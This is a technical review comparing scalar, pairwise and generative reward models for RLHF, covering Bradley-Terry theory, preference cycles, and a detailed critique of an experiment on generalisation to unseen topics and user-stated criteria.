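# Judging responses together or one at a time: how pairwise, joint and scalar reward models generalise to new criteria and topics

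## How preference judges are built and tested

A preference judge is a model that predicts which of two or more responses to a prompt a person would prefer. It is nearly always a language model, either retrained for the job or given instructions. Developers use preference judges to improve other language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is usually called a "reward model". It rates a chatbot's answers during training, and an optimiser adjusts the chatbot towards answers with higher ratings. Best-of-N sampling is simpler and does not retrain the chatbot. The chatbot writes N answers, and the system returns the one the judge rates highest.

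Some judges score each response separately. Others use joint comparison, which puts the candidates together in one input so the model can compare them before judging. In use, a judge will face topics, users and standards of quality that were not in its training data, and several research groups have asked whether joint comparison helps in these cases.

### Preference records

Most judges are built from preference records, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of collecting them. People compare two responses to a prompt and record a win, a loss or a tie, or mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one. Some projects ask them to rank four or more responses at once. Developers then convert the results into sets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. They collect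 these comparisons because RLHF needs a reward to optimise, and people can choose between two answers even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

The labels can come from a model instead of people. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work that builds preference pairs from GPT-4's numerical ratings.

A label also doesn't always mark a mistake in the losing response. For creative and everyday requests, it mostly records taste. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) studied 10,794 records of such requests from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from competing models. About 79% of the records had a clear winner, but when two annotators reviewed 50 of them, they found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of cases.

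### Three kinds of judge

A scalar reward head is a small output layer on a language model. The model takes the prompt and one response as a single text and turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. The head then converts the last token's vector into one number, which is the response's score. The same model and head score the other response in a separate run, so neither score depends on the competing response.

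Training needs a link between the two numbers and the label. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives step by step. Suppose each response has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and beats its rival with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number at all, then divide top and bottom by e^r₁. What remains is

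P(response 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner:

ranking loss = −log σ( r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected) )

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the chosen response a probability of σ(0.8), or about 0.69, of being preferred, and the loss is about 0.37. If the label were reversed, the model would have given the preferred response a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would be 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, since the loss depends only on the difference. A score of 1.2 therefore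 means nothing by itself, and the loss doesn't tie scores on one prompt to scores on another.

A pairwise classifier takes the prompt and both responses in one input and produces a single number, f, which σ turns into the probability that response A wins. Jia and colleagues train theirs with binary cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for yes-or-no classification. With y = 1 if the label favours A and y = 0 if it favours B,

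cross-entropy = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p = σ( f(prompt, A, B) )

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each labelled pair. If f is 0.8 and A is the labelled winner, p is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, just as before. With a scalar head, the 0.8 is the difference between scores from two separate runs, whereas here it comes from one run over both texts. Jia and colleagues argue that the single run lets the model compare the texts token by token and catch subtle contrasts that separately computed scores can miss. They found that this approach did better on unseen criteria.

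A joint-comparison model's choice may depend on which response comes first, a weakness known as position bias that a scalar head doesn't have. A pairwise classifier also cannot rate a single response, and with more than two candidates it needs a plan for which pairs to compare. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six runs, while scoring them with a scalar head takes four.

A zero-shot judge is a general language model that has not been trained on preference data for the task. It gets a written instruction, the prompt and both responses, and writes its verdict as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a widely copied instruction from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The model must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the length and order of the responses. It must then explain its judgment briefly and end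 with a fixed code that shows whether response A is better, response B is better or they tie.

The standard built into such an instruction can mislead the judge. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The zero-shot judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, went through the factors one by one and chose the second response because it was more detailed. After training on preference data, the same model chose the first because the user had asked for two. A language model that is trained this way and still gives its verdict as text is called a generative reward model.

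### Four design choices that studies often change together

These designs differ in four respects: what the model reads, how its verdict is extracted, which loss trains it, and whether it was trained for the task at all. Each can vary somewhat independently of the others, so the designs do not fall on a single scale from "separate" to "joint".

The loss is the easiest part to separate from the input. Lee and colleagues study models that score each response alone and are trained on responses with numerical ratings. One method fits the ratings directly. The other fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt, so its loss is pairwise even though the model never reads two responses together.

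Conversely, a joint-comparison model can produce scalar scores and train with the traditional loss. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places all the candidates in one input, with separator tokens between them, and reads out a score r for each, a design known as multi-response scoring. The loss is cross-entropy over the scores: the negative logarithm of e^r for the best response divided by the sum of e^r over all N responses. With two candidates, this is the ranking loss.

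The same formula applies when a judge gives its verdict in words. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a judge that answers with a single token, "A" or "B". The model gives each label a raw score before choosing. If A is the right answer, the cross-entropy loss is −log σ(score of A − score of B). With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is again 0.37. *GRAM* also uses label smoothing, which moves a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong label. This adds ε times the score difference to the loss and so discourages very confident verdicts. At least for plain label prediction, a performance gap between a scalar head and a label-token judge is more likely to come from the input or the way the verdict is produced than from the loss.

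| Judge | What the model reads | How the verdict is read out | Loss | Trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward head | One response | A number | Ranking loss | Yes |
| Pairwise classifier | Both responses | One probability | Binary cross-entropy | Yes |
| Multi-response scoring | All N responses | A number for each | Cross-entropy over N scores | Yes |
| Generative reward model, label only | Both responses | A label token | Cross-entropy on the label | Yes |
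| Generative reward model with reasoning | Both responses | Written reasoning, then a label | Usually cross-entropy on reasoning and label | Yes |
| Zero-shot judge | Usually both responses | A label, with or without reasoning | None | No |

Scalar heads and zero-shot judges differ in training and output format as well as in whether they see both responses together, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of joint comparison. Mahan and colleagues varied output format and training separately. They tested an untrained Llama model on held-out records from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs on general instructions. The model reached 52.25% accuracy when it gave only a label, barely better than guessing, and 67.75% when it reasoned in writing first. These figures use a majority vote over 32 sampled verdicts, which may account for a little of the gain. Training the label-only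 version on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy to around 73 or 74%, level with a scalar head trained on the same data. The Llama judge saw both responses together in every test, so the first gain comes from the change in output format and the second from training.

Papers use "pointwise" in different ways. Jia and colleagues use it for a model that reads each response alone, while Lee and colleagues use it to describe a loss. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts judges by whether they produce a number, a written critique or both, and then by "scoring pattern", where pointwise means that every response receives its own score. The paper's own pointwise judge takes all the responses in one input, so it would not be pointwise in Jia and colleagues' sense.

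### Topic, criterion and dataset shift

A judge that does well on records similar to its training data may have learned little that generalises. Researchers therefore keep some material out of training and test the judge on it, and their choice of material determines what kind of generalisation the test measures.

In tests of topic shift, the prompts cover subjects absent from training. Jia and colleagues grouped their LMArena prompts into 87 fine-grained topics and reserved 980 test samples from eight of them.

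Criterion shift changes the stated standard for judging responses, such as "prefer concise answers". The same pair of responses can have opposite winners under "concise" and "detailed". Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt with its two responses and asked it why someone might prefer either one. They used these reasons as criteria to turn each original record into two, with the same responses but different criteria and opposite labels. A judge that ignores the criterion gets exactly one of the two records right, so it scores 50% however well it predicts the average user's preferences. Jia and colleagues then clustered the criteria and set aside 793 test samples from three broad groups. For example, a judge might train on criteria about tone and structure and see criteria about length only in the test.

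In a dataset-shift test, the test data comes from a different source than the training data. For example, Mahan and colleagues trained judges on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. This is the most realistic of the tests and the hardest to interpret, because the topics, the models that wrote the responses and the basis for the labels may all change at once. It is then impossible to tell from a drop in accuracy alone which change caused it.

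### Accuracy, chance levels and RewardBench

Pairwise accuracy is the share of records on which the judge picks the labelled winner. A scalar head picks the response it scores higher. Random guessing gives 50%, so 60% is a weak result. However, Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older preference test sets levels off between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagree with one another. A judge that scores 68% on such a set may therefore have little room to improve.

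RewardBench was an attempt to get round this with pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can check. Its main part has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets answers from strong models against clearly weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456) is built largely from trick cases, such as a polished response to a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) rewards refusal of dangerous or offensive requests, but 250 of its prompts only sound alarming and deserve an answer.
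- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and sound mathematical solutions with flawed ones.

About 17,200 more pairs come from earlier preference datasets and together count for half as much as a main section in the original overall score. This average can hide large differences between sections. For example, the leading open model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

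*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them written by real users and not previously released. In five of the six domains, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on the original.

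The exception is the Ties domain, which has 102 prompts that each have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge does well on it if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. The second condition requires a score for each response, which a verdict of only "A" or "B" does not provide.

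Malik and colleagues tested general language models as judges in two ways, putting all four responses in a single prompt or rating each response separately, and reported whichever worked better for each model. Their leaderboard therefore mixes joint comparison with separate scoring among the zero-shot judges, and readers cannot tell from the overall scores alone which method produced each one.

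## What theory says about scoring responses separately or together

A scalar reward head assigns each response one number, and the difference between two responses' numbers determines the predicted preference. This method cannot represent some patterns of preference, however large the model or the dataset. A joint-comparison model can represent them, but it lacks guarantees that scalar scores provide automatically.

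### What a single score assumes

Scores put all the responses to a prompt in one order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, a property called transitivity. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes the odds. The odds that A beats B are e^(r_A − r_B), so

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C by four to one.

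*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the assumptions about annotators behind this formula. Each response has one true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick A is exactly σ(r_A − r_B). A normal distribution instead gives the Thurstone model, which has a similar curve. Both models treat disagreement as random variation around one true score, so they are a poor description of annotators who apply different standards.

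The odds between two responses also stay the same whatever other responses are available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show how it fails for text. Suppose a system guesses a person's favourite pet by writing "dog", "cat" or "feline", and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Equal scores correctly predict an even split between "dog" and "cat". When "feline" is added, the same scores predict a third for each word, although people who prefer dogs have no reason to switch. The correct prediction is a half for "dog" and a quarter for each synonym.

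This can reverse a reward model's ranking. Xu and colleagues used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. When most annotators preferred the GPT-4 answers, a model trained on pairs scored those answers higher, but a model trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher. Suppose 60% of annotators want an informative answer and split evenly among three similar ones. Each of those gets 20% of the choices, while the short answer gets 40%. The best-fitting scores then make the short answer twice as strong as each informative one.

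Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairs. It is more of a concern for multi-response scoring, which uses the same loss to train on a choice among N candidates. A model that reads all the candidates can at least learn different odds for pairs and for sets of four, provided its training data includes both, whereas a scalar head has to use the same scores for both.

### A cycle that no score can reproduce

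Suppose three criteria matter equally and rank three responses as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
| Depth | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Response A ranks above B on clarity and brevity, B ranks above C on clarity and depth, and C ranks above A on depth and brevity. If each annotator applies one of these three criteria at random, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A scalar head cannot represent these preferences, because its scores would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A.

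A scalar reward model minimises the ranking loss here by giving all three responses the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, and its average loss is 0.693. A pairwise classifier can output f = 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for A against B, B against C and C against A. That gives the correct probability of two thirds each time and an average loss of 0.637. The gap is wider in accuracy. The best strict orders, such as A, B, C, go against the majority on one pair in three and match about 56% of the individual labels, while the classifier matches 67%.

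*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when labels depend on something missing from the model's input, such as each annotator's criterion, training with the ranking loss orders responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. In the cycle, this is one half for all three responses, so they tie. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this rule holds in the limit of unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible score. Real datasets are sparse, so a trained scalar head would probably break the tie by accident.

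*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that, under the Borda count, adding an option can also reverse the order of two others. Suppose three of five people prefer B to R. When G is added, those three rank the options B, R, G, and the other two rank them R, G, B. On average R beats its rivals 70% of the time and B only 60%, so the fitted scores put R first, although nobody has changed their mind about B and R. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the preference between two responses doesn't depend on which others are available, yet the scores it learns depend on which responses are in the dataset. A pairwise classifier with enough data would still give B a 60% chance against R.

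A scalar head that takes the criterion as input, along with the prompt and response, can get every label right, because each row of the table ranks the three responses in a consistent order. It can score A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0 for clarity, 0, 2 and 1 for depth, and 1, 0 and 2 for brevity. A joint model that isn't given the criterion can get at most 67% of the labels right. Cycles of this kind are therefore no reason to expect joint comparison to do better on tests that state the criterion.

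The argument holds only if the criterion puts responses in a consistent order. "Overall quality" may combine several narrower standards and so bring the cycle back. Psychologists have also found that people's own choices can be intransitive, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites this as one of its motivations.

### Representing cycles without reading responses together

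Zhang and colleagues keep the separate runs but replace each response's single number with a vector, in what they call a general preference model. In the simplest version each response gets two coordinates, and the preference score for A over B is

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The logistic function turns s into a probability as before. Swapping A and B flips the sign of s, so the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to one. If the second coordinate is the same constant c for every response, s becomes c(r_A − r_B), which gives the Bradley-Terry model again.

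With two free coordinates, the model can represent the cycle by making A, B and C vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. The score for A over B is the sine of the angle between them, about 0.87, and B over C and C over A get the same score. The model multiplies this score by a scale that it computes from the prompt. A scale of 0.8 gives 0.69, which produces the two-to-one odds. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with more coordinates can represent any set of pairwise scores in which swapping two responses flips the sign. Comparing K responses takes K runs of the language model, as with a scalar head, plus a little arithmetic.

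They tested this on four sets of cyclic preferences built from UltraFeedback, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The vector model reached 100% on all four, while a scalar head scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single ranking can get at most two of a cycle's three comparisons right, so the scalar head's best results were close to its ceiling of 67%. The test pairs were new but came from the training dataset, so the results are evidence of what the models can represent and only weak evidence of how they would do on new topics.

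On RewardBench, using vectors raised the Gemma model's average from 74.9 to 82.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 90.6 to 91.9. The ability to represent cyclic preferences probably doesn't explain these gains, because RewardBench tests single pairs, which a scalar head could in principle get right. The extra dimensions may instead have made training easier, especially for the smaller model.

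*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* (2026) describes another way to score responses separately. Its model gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings, and A's chance of winning is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every distribution has the same bell-like "Gumbel" shape and only its position varies. If the distributions can take any shape, preferences can form cycles. For example, if each response has three equally likely ratings, 2, 4 and 9 for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

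A single number per response can't represent a cycle of preferences, but representing one doesn't require joint comparison. Only joint comparison lets a model relate the texts before compressing them, for example by checking two calculations against each other line by line. The theory of cycles doesn't cover how much this helps.

### What a joint model gives up

With scalar scores, swapping the responses turns r_A − r_B into r_B − r_A, so the same response is preferred in either order. A pairwise classifier computes f(prompt, A, B) and f(prompt, B, A) in separate runs over different texts, so the two results need not agree. For example, it might give A a probability of 0.69 when A comes first and B a probability of 0.60 when B comes first, favouring the first response both times.

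Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how language models process text. The models encode each token's position, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. Shuffling the response order during training helps, but they report that the output is still highly asymmetric.

A developer can enforce the reversal by running both orders and averaging the results, as Wang and colleagues do. In the example, A gets 0.69 in one order and 0.40 in the other. The average is about 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for B. This doubles the number of runs and does not make the verdicts transitive.

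Intransitive verdicts are a problem when the system needs one winner, as in best-of-N sampling. Wang and colleagues use their joint judge to score each response by its probability of beating a single reference answer. This produces a single ranking, but the ranking depends on the reference. In the cycle above, with A as the reference, C scores two thirds and B one third. The system would return C, although annotators prefer B to C by two to one.

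Mahan and colleagues describe modelling the preference directly as "strictly more general" than assuming a score for each response. This is true of what the two designs can represent, but the extra generality can be a disadvantage when preferences do form an order. A scalar head that has learned to score A above B and B above C also scores A above C. A joint model has to learn that consistency from data, and may not apply it to unfamiliar material.

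### Why the loss is often the same

Papers often present the choice between a label-token judge and a scalar head as one between classification and a ranking loss. Wang and colleagues' derivation shows how little separates the two. Let Z_A and Z_B be the raw scores, or logits, that a joint judge gives to the label tokens "A" and "B", and let d = Z_A − Z_B. If the model chooses only between these two tokens, then

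P("A") = e^Z_A / (e^Z_A + e^Z_B) = σ(d), and P("B") = σ(−d)

If A is the right answer, label smoothing sets the targets at 1 − ε for "A" and ε for "B", and the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

Since σ(−d) = e^(−d) σ(d), the last logarithm equals log σ(d) − d. Substituting it, the terms in ε log σ(d) cancel, and what remains is

loss = −log σ(d) + εd

The first term is the ranking loss on the two logits, and the second is a regularisation term that penalises a large gap d between them. The ranking loss alone keeps falling as d grows, so training with only that term would always reward more confidence. Adding the regularisation term puts the minimum loss at σ(d) = 1 − ε. Wang and colleagues chose ε = 0.1, so the loss is lowest when the judge is 90% confident, where d is about 2.2.

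The two judges still differ in their input, since Z_A and Z_B each depend on both responses. The label "classification versus ranking loss" therefore often describes a difference in the model's input.

Sun and colleagues propose a "classification" model that, despite what the name may suggest, reads every response alone. They split each preference record into two training examples, one response labelled as a winner and the other as a loser, and train an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier's logit for "winner" is the response's score.

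Their reason is that the Bradley-Terry form provides more than many uses need. To pick the best of N responses, a judge only needs to rank them correctly, a condition they call order consistency. Cubing every score would distort the predicted probabilities but leave the winner unchanged. The form is still useful for anyone who needs the probabilities, and the spacing between scores can matter in reinforcement learning, where the optimiser works with average rewards.

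Sun and colleagues also explain why the Bradley-Terry model works with few comparisons per response. A public leaderboard of 130 chatbots drew on 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each chatbot on average, whereas a response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one. The reward model can still score responses because it learns a function from a numerical representation of the text to a score, so each comparison also affects the scores of similar texts. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the learned score differences approach the true ones.

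That proof assumes that a true score exists and varies smoothly, so it doesn't cover the cycle. It also bounds the average error only on data like the training data, so it doesn't cover new topics or criteria. Separate scoring still can't represent the cycle with their alternative loss, because the classifier estimates how likely a response is to win a random comparison, which is one half for A, B and C alike.

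### Whether the judge takes the prompt into account

A stated criterion helps only if the judge uses it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that a scalar head can learn to score responses largely without using the prompt. In a typical dataset, each pair of responses appears once, with one prompt. The ranking loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, and the model can learn to do this using only features of the responses, such as length or format. The loss does not penalise the model for giving the same responses identical scores under a different prompt.

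They checked this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, by pairing responses from its training data with prompts taken at random from the same data. The score gaps stayed centred on their original values. Some of that is reasonable, since a garbled answer is bad under any prompt. But if the gaps hardly change when the prompt does, the model is mostly scoring responses without regard to the prompt.

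To measure the effect, Mao and colleagues split the score gap between two responses into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the amount they must subtract so that, averaged over prompts, the model has no preference between the two responses. In symbols, it is the value g that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(gap − g) = 1/2

If two equally likely prompts give gaps of 3 and 1, g is 2 and the prompt adds or subtracts only 1 point. If the gaps were 2 and −2, g would be 0 and the preference would depend entirely on the prompt. The name "information-theoretic" comes from the derivation, which requires the prompt-related part to share no information with the model's average preference across prompts.

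A criterion is normally part of the prompt, so a head that ignores the prompt also ignores the criterion and scores 50% on Jia and colleagues' paired records with opposite labels. Training on such pairs should remove the shortcut. If the score gap g between two responses stays the same whatever the criterion, the combined loss on a pair of records is −log σ(g) − log σ(−g), which is lowest at g = 0, where the model is guessing, so the model can only do better by using the criterion.

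Mao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. They took half of the records in SHP, a public preference dataset, and made a copy of each with an added instruction to answer at the greatest or the least possible length. They chose the instruction that favoured the rejected response and reversed the label. When they trained a scalar head on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the prompt-free part dominated its scores and favoured the responses that the original annotators had rejected, even though the model should have learned to use the instruction to tell the copies from the originals. Its RewardBench average was 46.4, compared with 52.0 for a model trained only on the original records.

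Both averages are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and most of the drop came from the Reasoning section, so the benchmark figures are weak evidence about larger judges. The scores themselves are more informative because they show that reversed labels don't guarantee a small model will follow the instruction. Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap brought the average back to 51.6 with the same scalar design, so the training procedure caused at least part of the problem.

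Mao and colleagues suggest that a judge that reads the prompt and both responses together "may mitigate" the problem. They left such judges out of their analysis because position bias makes the score gap hard to interpret. Joint models can also learn the shortcut, since a pairwise classifier can lower its loss by picking the longer response without using the prompt.

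## A direct test on unseen topics and unseen criteria

When the criterion is stated, a scalar head and a pairwise classifier can both, in principle, get every label right. To see how close each comes in practice, Jia and colleagues trained both on the same data, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-4B, and tested them on topics and criteria held out of training. The pairwise classifier beat the scalar head by more than 20 percentage points on both the new topics and the new criteria. This gap is surprisingly large, and it could have several causes because of how they made the data.

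They wanted to build a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by each user's own standards, since ordinary leaderboards reflect only the average user's preferences. This requires a judge that takes the user's criteria as input, which they call a customizable reward model.

### From votes to criteria

The test started from the 10,794 LMArena records. Jia and colleagues had excluded prompts that call for technical accuracy, non-English conversations and votes that rated both responses as bad. Users preferred the first response in 38.4% of the records and the second in 40.4%, and declared a tie in the rest.

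GPT-4o read each prompt and its two responses, A and B, but not the vote, then wrote one list of criteria that favours A and one that favours B. Its instructions were to keep the criteria general and leave out details of the particular conversation. Each list has between four and five criteria on average, and the whole collection has 95,511 different ones. About 52% concern content, 26% style and 13% structure.

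Each response is the right answer under the list of criteria written for it. Suppose a user asks for a poem about autumn, and response A is long and vivid while response B has four plain lines. A's list might include rich imagery and emotional depth, and B's might include brevity and simple language.

The user's vote therefore only sorts the records into those that agree with it and those that go against it, and does not affect the labels. The paper also reports no human check that A is the better response under A's list, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the preference that GPT-4o's list was meant to produce. Most of the labels are probably sound, since GPT-4.1's judgements match about 92% of them without training on the data.

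### The held-out sets and the altered lists

The tests use both records from each of the 980 response pairs held out by topic and the 793 held out by criterion group. The paper doesn't explain how the split treats a list whose criteria belong to several groups, so some training lists may have contained criteria close to the held-out ones. GPT-4o also wrote every list under the same instructions, so the criterion test covers new criteria written in a familiar style. A real user's phrasing could differ much more.

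Real users would also rarely supply a list that fits a pair of responses this well. To imitate less helpful users, Jia and colleagues made three altered versions of the records that go against the vote:

- In the first they removed criteria at random, which left about two per list.
- In the second they added criteria unrelated to those on the opposing list, for an average of about six and a half.
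- In the third they replaced some criteria with ones that favour the other response. Most of the originals stayed, so the label did too. If three criteria favour A and two favour B, for example, A is still the right answer.

They also added altered lists to the training data. Their main accuracy figure is the average over five test sets: the records that agree with the vote, the records that go against it, and the three altered versions.

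### A gap in level, with little change between the tests

The table separates the original lists from the five-set average. The first figure in each half is the mean of the two unaltered sets.

| Judge | New topics, original lists | New topics, all five sets | New criteria, original lists | New criteria, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise classifier, 4B | 97.3 | 95.6 | 97.3 | 94.6 |
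| The same, without altered lists in training | 96.9 | 93.9 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Scalar head with ranking loss, 4B | 77.2 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 70.9 |
| Zero-shot judge, 4B | 82.4 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 69.7 |
| Zero-shot judge, GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 84.6 | 91.5 | 83.3 |
| Pairwise classifier, 0.6B | 66.1 | 61.6 | 55.1 | 51.8 |

Averaged over the five sets, accuracy is lower on new criteria than on new topics by 6 points for the zero-shot 4B judge, 1 point for the pairwise classifier and 0.2 points for the scalar head. The scalar head's weakness is therefore its low accuracy on both tests. With this many pairs, sampling error alone could move the scalar head's difference by a point or two, so the results don't show which trained model loses less accuracy on new criteria. They also don't support the idea that scoring responses separately fails when the criteria are new.

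The paper has no test on familiar topics with familiar criteria, so the scalar head's 71% is hard to interpret. If it also scored 71% on familiar material, it never learned the task well, whereas a score of 95% there would mean that it learned the task but failed to generalise. Another test set, drawn at random from the same topics and criteria as the training data, would distinguish these two cases.

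The zero-shot judge's 6-point fall comes mostly from the altered lists. Its accuracy drops by about 2 points on the original lists, from 82.4 to 80.1, while its average on the altered lists drops from 71 to 63. It wasn't trained on any of these records, so both tests are equally unseen to it. The criterion test is harder for this model, especially with altered lists.

On the original lists, the scalar head is about 5 points less accurate on each test than the zero-shot judge made from the same language model, even though it was trained on thousands of records. The judge had instructions and could read both responses. Seeing both responses may explain the gap, but so might poor training of the scalar head.

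The scalar head does at least use the criteria. On new topics it scores 78.4% when the label agrees with the vote and 76.0% when it doesn't. A judge that ignored the criteria and scored 78.4% in the first case would score about 21.6% in the second. The pairwise classifier scores 97.0% and 97.5%, whereas GPT-4.1 drops from 95.7% to 89.3%. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop to a built-in preference for what most people like. Training on opposite labels seems to remove most of that preference in both designs.

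The altered lists add to the classifier's lead. These are the results on new topics when the label goes against the vote:

| Judge | Original list | Criteria removed | Criteria added | Criteria replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise classifier, 4B | 97.5 | 94.1 | 95.9 | 93.5 |
| Scalar head, 4B | 76.0 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| Zero-shot judge, 4B | 78.6 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 67.9 |
| Zero-shot judge, GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 72.1 |

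GPT-4.1 loses 17 points when criteria are replaced, but some of those errors may be reasonable. The label gives every criterion equal weight, so the side with more criteria wins. A judge that gives one strong criterion more weight than two weak ones is marked wrong. The trained models could learn this counting rule in training, unlike GPT-4.1. On the original lists, the 4B classifier leads GPT-4.1 by 5 or 6 points, about half its average lead of 11 points.

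Training on altered lists explains little of the classifier's advantage, since leaving them out lowers its score by only 1.7 points on new topics and 0.8 on new criteria. Model size matters much more. The 0.6-billion-parameter classifier reads both responses together, as the larger versions do, but averages only 61.6% on new topics and 51.8% on new criteria, which is close to guessing. At 1.7 billion parameters, the averages rise to 90.2% and 89.3%. The 8-billion-parameter model does no better than the 4-billion one.

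### Predicting the vote when no criterion is given

Jia and colleagues also trained a pairwise classifier without criteria. It predicted the users' original choices 64.6% of the time on the topic set and 62.3% on the criterion set. The untrained 4B model scored 59.5% and 65.1%, so training improved accuracy on the topic set but reduced it on the criterion set.

Seven released scalar reward models averaged between 60.0% and 68.7% over the same two sets. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 67.9% and 69.4%, higher than the pairwise classifier on both. It is a larger model with different training data, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, reading the responses together gave no visible advantage in predicting what people chose. No experiment here trained a scalar head on the same votes without criteria. If such a model also reached about 63%, the large gap would be specific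 to the GPT-4o lists.

Disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on these votes too, since users value different qualities, as Arena, the company behind the website, points out.

### Does token-level comparison explain the gap?

Jia and colleagues attribute the classifier's lead to token-by-token comparison. They add that a criterion such as a preference for detailed, in-depth answers is relative. There is no universal standard for how much detail is enough, so a judge has to compare the two responses.

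That second argument is weaker than it looks. A scalar head scores each response separately, but it doesn't need a standard for what counts as detailed. It only has to give the more detailed response a higher score, because the ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

The gap also cannot come from limits on what a scalar score can represent. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry score fits if and only if the log odds of the preferences add up to zero around every closed loop of responses.

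Each prompt and list of criteria in this dataset comes with only one pair of responses, so there are no such loops to check. Scoring A as 1 and B as 0 under the list that favours A, and the reverse under the list that favours B, is enough to get both records right.

The remaining claim is that learning to judge which of two texts fits the list better may be easier than learning a scale on which any text can be placed. Small errors in two separately computed scores can reverse the order of two similar responses, while the classifier can give more weight to the passages where the texts differ. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because switching from one design to the other changes both the input and the loss.

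The loss is probably the smaller change, since both losses use the same logistic formula. The training settings could matter more. All the models were trained with the same learning rate for at most three passes through the data, stopping early after three checks without improvement. The paper doesn't report whether these settings suited the scalar head as well as the classifier.

Further experiments would narrow this down. The simplest is to report the scalar head's accuracy on its own training records. A figure near 77% would mean it failed to fit labels it could have fitted, which would suggest that the optimisation was at fault. Another is multi-response scoring, which would change the input but keep the ranking loss.

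The third is to compress each response into a vector separately and then compare the two vectors with a small classifier. If this model matched the full classifier, token-level comparison would be unnecessary. If it did no better than the scalar head, Jia and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

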